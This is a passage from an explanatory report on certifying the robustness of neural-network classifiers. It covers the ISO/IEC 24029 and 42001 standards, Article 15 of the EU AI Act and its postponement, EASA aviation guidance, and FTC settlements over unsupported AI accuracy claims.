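3. **Is it a bound or an estimate?** It is a lower bound. If a vendor offers an estimate, the buyer should also ask which attacks it ran and how many queries each one used.
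4. **On which inputs?** The researchers chose 48 test photographs at random. Even with no failed proofs among them, the failure rate on new photographs from the same source could be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence.
5. **For which deployed version?** The proofs are for the LeakyReLU network. An airline that used the original SiLU network would have no certificate, even though both are versions of YOLOv5 for the same task. A buyer should ask for a digital fingerprint of the model file that the vendor checked and compare it with the file in service.

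## What standards and law require of a robustness claim

No standard or law described here appears to set a radius that every classifier must reach. International standards specify how a company should state and test a robustness claim. European law requires an "appropriate" level of robustness for certain systems but gives no number, so the company must choose and justify a level.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

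ISO and IEC, two organisations that publish international standards, have a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that gives background and contains no requirements. It divides assessment methods into three groups:

- Statistical methods measure performance on chosen data and compare the result with a threshold. An example is accuracy on images with added noise.
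- Formal methods prove that a property holds for every input in a stated domain. CROWN and branch and bound belong here.
- Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement, as in a field trial.

Certifai's score is closest to the statistical group because it is an average over tested inputs. Randomized smoothing falls between two groups because it combines a theorem with vote shares estimated from samples.

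Part 1 defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which can include hardware failure. A certificate proves only stability, meaning that the output stays the same when the input changes within the perturbation set. Part 1 notes that a stable system may still not be robust. An example is a classifier that gives every applicant the same answer.

Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a full standard on formal methods. Anyone who uses it to claim stability has to state at least the range of inputs covered, the range of possible outputs and the property they expect to hold. The property can be a yes-or-no question about a fixed threshold, like a check at a single radius. It can also be open-ended, such as using bisection to find the largest stable domain. A comparison of two networks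 is accurate only if both perform the same task and the user proves the same property for both on the same domain.

The analysis ends in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The two-unit network f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (1, 0.5) can produce all three:

| Claim | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Class stays A for ℓ∞ changes up to 0.10 | CROWN | Proof, because f is at least 0.1 |
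| Class stays A for ℓ∞ changes up to 0.10 | Interval bound propagation | Inconclusive, because the lower bound is −0.1 |
| Class stays A for ℓ∞ changes up to 0.15 | Complete verifier | Counterexample at (1.15, 0.35), where f = −0.1 |

The claim in each row has the form that Part 2 requires, but whether 0.10 is large enough depends on what the network is used for.

Part 2 separates local properties, which concern changes around one test input, from global ones, which cover every permitted input. Global properties are harder to specify, especially for images, where a single pixel value has no meaning of its own.

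Part 2 covers three properties besides stability. Sensitivity concerns how much an output varies, relevance concerns which inputs influence it most, and reachability concerns what happens when a system acts repeatedly in its environment. ISO/IEC gives the example of an aircraft collision avoidance network that must never steer the aircraft into a collision. A certificate for a single piece of turn advice can't establish that the network meets this requirement, because a collision may result from a long sequence of decisions.

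### The draft on statistical methods

The newest part is ISO/IEC (2025), a December 2025 draft of Part 3, on statistical methods. ISO/IEC lists voting on it as closed. The draft requires a company to set a threshold for the drop in performance before the assessment and justify its choice in writing. If the drop stays below the threshold, the system counts as robust in that respect.

The threshold and the choice of attack can both determine whether a model passes. When Niewzwaag and colleagues attacked selected fields of loan applications, a logistic regression's AUC fell by 0.042, so the model would pass with a threshold of 0.05 and fail with one of 0.03. When the attack could change every field, the AUC fell by at least 0.12, and the model would fail at both thresholds.

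For attacks, the draft suggests measuring the share of inputs that a model misclassifies when each input can be changed by up to a fixed amount. Counting Certifai's saved counterfactuals within a chosen distance would give a similar figure, but only a lower limit on the true share.

The draft also covers methods such as CLEVER, which estimate a lower bound from a local Lipschitz constant and extreme value theory. It recommends them only for comparing models, not as an absolute measure of robustness. It describes another group, which estimates the probability of failure by sampling, as "not sound".

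The draft recommends a new assessment if a company moves a network to different hardware. The assessment has to account for changes in rounding and in the order of calculations. This addresses the problem that Murray and others found with proofs that assume exact arithmetic.

None of the three parts appears to set a minimum radius. A universal minimum would make little sense, because what a radius means depends on the norm and the units. Numalis calls itself a major contributor to the series.

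### ISO/IEC 42001 and the certification of Accelleo

A company can also obtain a conformity certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. The standard applies to an organisation's management system for AI, including its policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling risk.

BSI's *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification* (2026) reports that the British standards body certified Accelleo, a British company that supplies AI to the defence sector. The audit examined the company's AI governance, risk management and project delivery practices. The certification covers the company's advisory services, AI technologies and computing infrastructure, but the announcement does not mention any perturbation set, radius or test of a particular model.

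An auditor could check whether a company has defined and run tests for its models, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not prescribe a radius. A company that requires a certificate for 90% of test inputs and one that runs only ordinary accuracy tests could both have management systems that meet the standard. If a company retrains its model after the audit, its conformity certificate remains valid, but any earlier robustness certificates do not apply to the new model.

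Accelleo's head of information security, James Hannam, says in the announcement that assurance in defence "cannot rely on a single standard". He mentions the company's own testing and monitoring methods but gives no results from them. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certification bodies, companies may not use a management system mark in a way that suggests a product has been certified.

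### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. High-risk systems include models that assess individuals' creditworthiness, so many of the loan models Certifai can scan would fall under the Act.

The article treats robustness and adversarial examples separately. Its paragraph on robustness concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and allows solutions such as backup systems. The paragraph on cybersecurity covers adversarial examples, poisoned training data and attacks on confidential information. The Act therefore uses "robustness" more narrowly than machine learning researchers do. A certified radius can matter for both paragraphs, because it covers accidental noise as well as deliberate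 changes.

The requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them six days before most were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on the type of system:

| System | Requirements apply from | Who assesses conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | 2 December 2027 | The provider itself |
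| Biometric identification | 2 December 2027 | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise an outside body |
| Safety component of a medical device | 2 August 2028 | Whoever the rules for the device require, often an outside body |
| Safety component of an aircraft | Set by aviation law | Aviation authorities |

The provider is the company that develops the system or has it developed under its own name. A lender that builds its own credit model therefore does the assessment itself, though national authorities can later inspect the model's documentation. Governments designate the outside bodies in the table, called notified bodies, for particular kinds of system.

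Systems in use before the new dates generally stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Union does not specify in its explanation of this rule whether ordinary retraining counts as such a change. A lender could therefore retrain its model and remain exempt without anyone checking the retrained model's robustness.

### The missing European standards

Harmonised standards are meant to translate the Act's general wording into technical requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews each standard. If it accepts the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

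Work on the standards is late. In CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two European standards organisations announced exceptional measures to speed it up. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the quality management standard EN 18286:2026 as published. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns how a company organises its work.

The standard on robustness is much further behind. The non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, refers to a draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. That number now belongs to a draft on transparency, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Robustness has become a separate project, EN 18229-5. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both this project and one on accuracy. Some of the earlier text may carry over, but providers have no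 finished European standard on robustness to follow.

The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is closer to completion. It entered public comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. It may matter more for attacks on classifiers than the robustness standard, because Article 15 places adversarial examples under cybersecurity.

### What would count as evidence

The Act does not prescribe a method, so a provider could include either a search-based score or a certified radius in its technical documentation. The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and record the methods and results.

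A high Certifai score would be weak evidence, because the secret scaling function makes it hard for the provider to justify a threshold. The saved distances would be more useful than the score if the provider also documented the search settings.

A certified radius is stronger evidence of robustness if it covers realistic changes. Suppose a lender shows that applicants can plausibly misstate each numeric field by at most 0.05 after rescaling, and certifies that radius for 92% of its test applications. It can then explain where the radius comes from and what it protects against. The lender still has to deal with the other 8%, poisoned training data and technical faults, which the certificates don't cover.

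### Formal proofs in aviation

Aviation has long accepted formal proofs for conventional software. DO-333, a supplement to the industry's main software standard, lets developers replace some tests with proofs if they justify that the method is sound.

In its machine learning guidance, last revised in 2024, EASA expects developers of neural networks to verify that a trained model is stable and remains robust in adverse conditions. Developers can use formal methods or tests to do this. In November 2025, EASA opened a public consultation on a first set of detailed specifications.

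In *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace worked through the example of a network that uses sensor readings to estimate how much longer an aircraft bearing will last. The output is a number, so the requirement limits how much sensor noise can change it. Suppose the network estimates 100 flight hours, and the developer allows noise to change this by at most 10. If a verifier proves that the estimate stays between 94 and 107 for all permitted noise, the requirement holds for that input. A proven range of 85 to 112 would not show whether the requirement holds, because the range may be wider than the estimates the network can actually produce.

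A second requirement is that the estimate not rise when the signs of wear get worse. A verifier can check this over a whole range of readings. The same kind of check would expose the error in CognitiveScale's diabetes example, where a lower glucose level led to a prediction of diabetes.

Network size remains a problem, as Saimple's results on aircraft damage detection showed, so a company that wants approval for a large image network will still need extensive testing.

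Local proofs can be more useful if a verifier checks for one particularly harmful error instead of ruling out every change of class, because the narrower property may be provable over a larger radius. This idea comes from research on cars that share control with a driver. *Verification of the learned model*, by Grese and Pasareanu, considers a network that classifies a driver's reaction time as slow, medium or fast. A verifier can check only whether the network labels a fast driver as slow.

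Grese and Pasareanu also describe grouping similar examples with the same label and verifying a region around the centre of each group. These regions are usually larger than those around single inputs. While the car is in use, a monitor can check whether a new input falls inside a verified region. If it does, the network is proven to give it that region's label; otherwise, the car can respond more cautiously.

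### Unsupported claims about AI

Advertising law applies whether or not a company follows any of these standards. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. Under its 1984 policy on advertising, a company that says "tests prove" something must have at least the evidence it claims to have.

No decided case appears to concern a certified radius, but the FTC's December 2024 action against IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, comes close. The FTC accused the company of claiming, without adequate evidence, that its software had no racial or gender bias and that nobody could trick it with a photo or video.

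The case ended in a settlement, which the FTC made final in January 2025, so no court ruled on the allegations. IntelliVision may not misrepresent its software's accuracy, bias or ability to detect such tricks. It needs competent and reliable testing to support such claims, and must keep records of the methods, results and images used.

A second settlement involved Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that the underlying model had been trained mainly on academic writing and was only 53% accurate on general text. A robustness figure can mislead in the same way if a vendor measures it on one group of customers and advertises it for all customers.

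European law has similar rules. Courts can require advertisers to prove their factual claims, including claims made to other businesses. Consumer law also forbids companies from falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved their products. A lender with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could break this rule by telling consumers that BSI had certified its loan model.

The lender in the earlier example could support a claim that, for 92% of tested applications, its model's answer stays the same when each numeric field changes by up to 0.05. It would need the verifier's records and would have to name the model version. By contrast, the promise in Red Hat Marketplace's Certifai listing that AI systems "cannot be fooled" closely resembles IntelliVision's claim, although no authority appears to have taken action over the listing.
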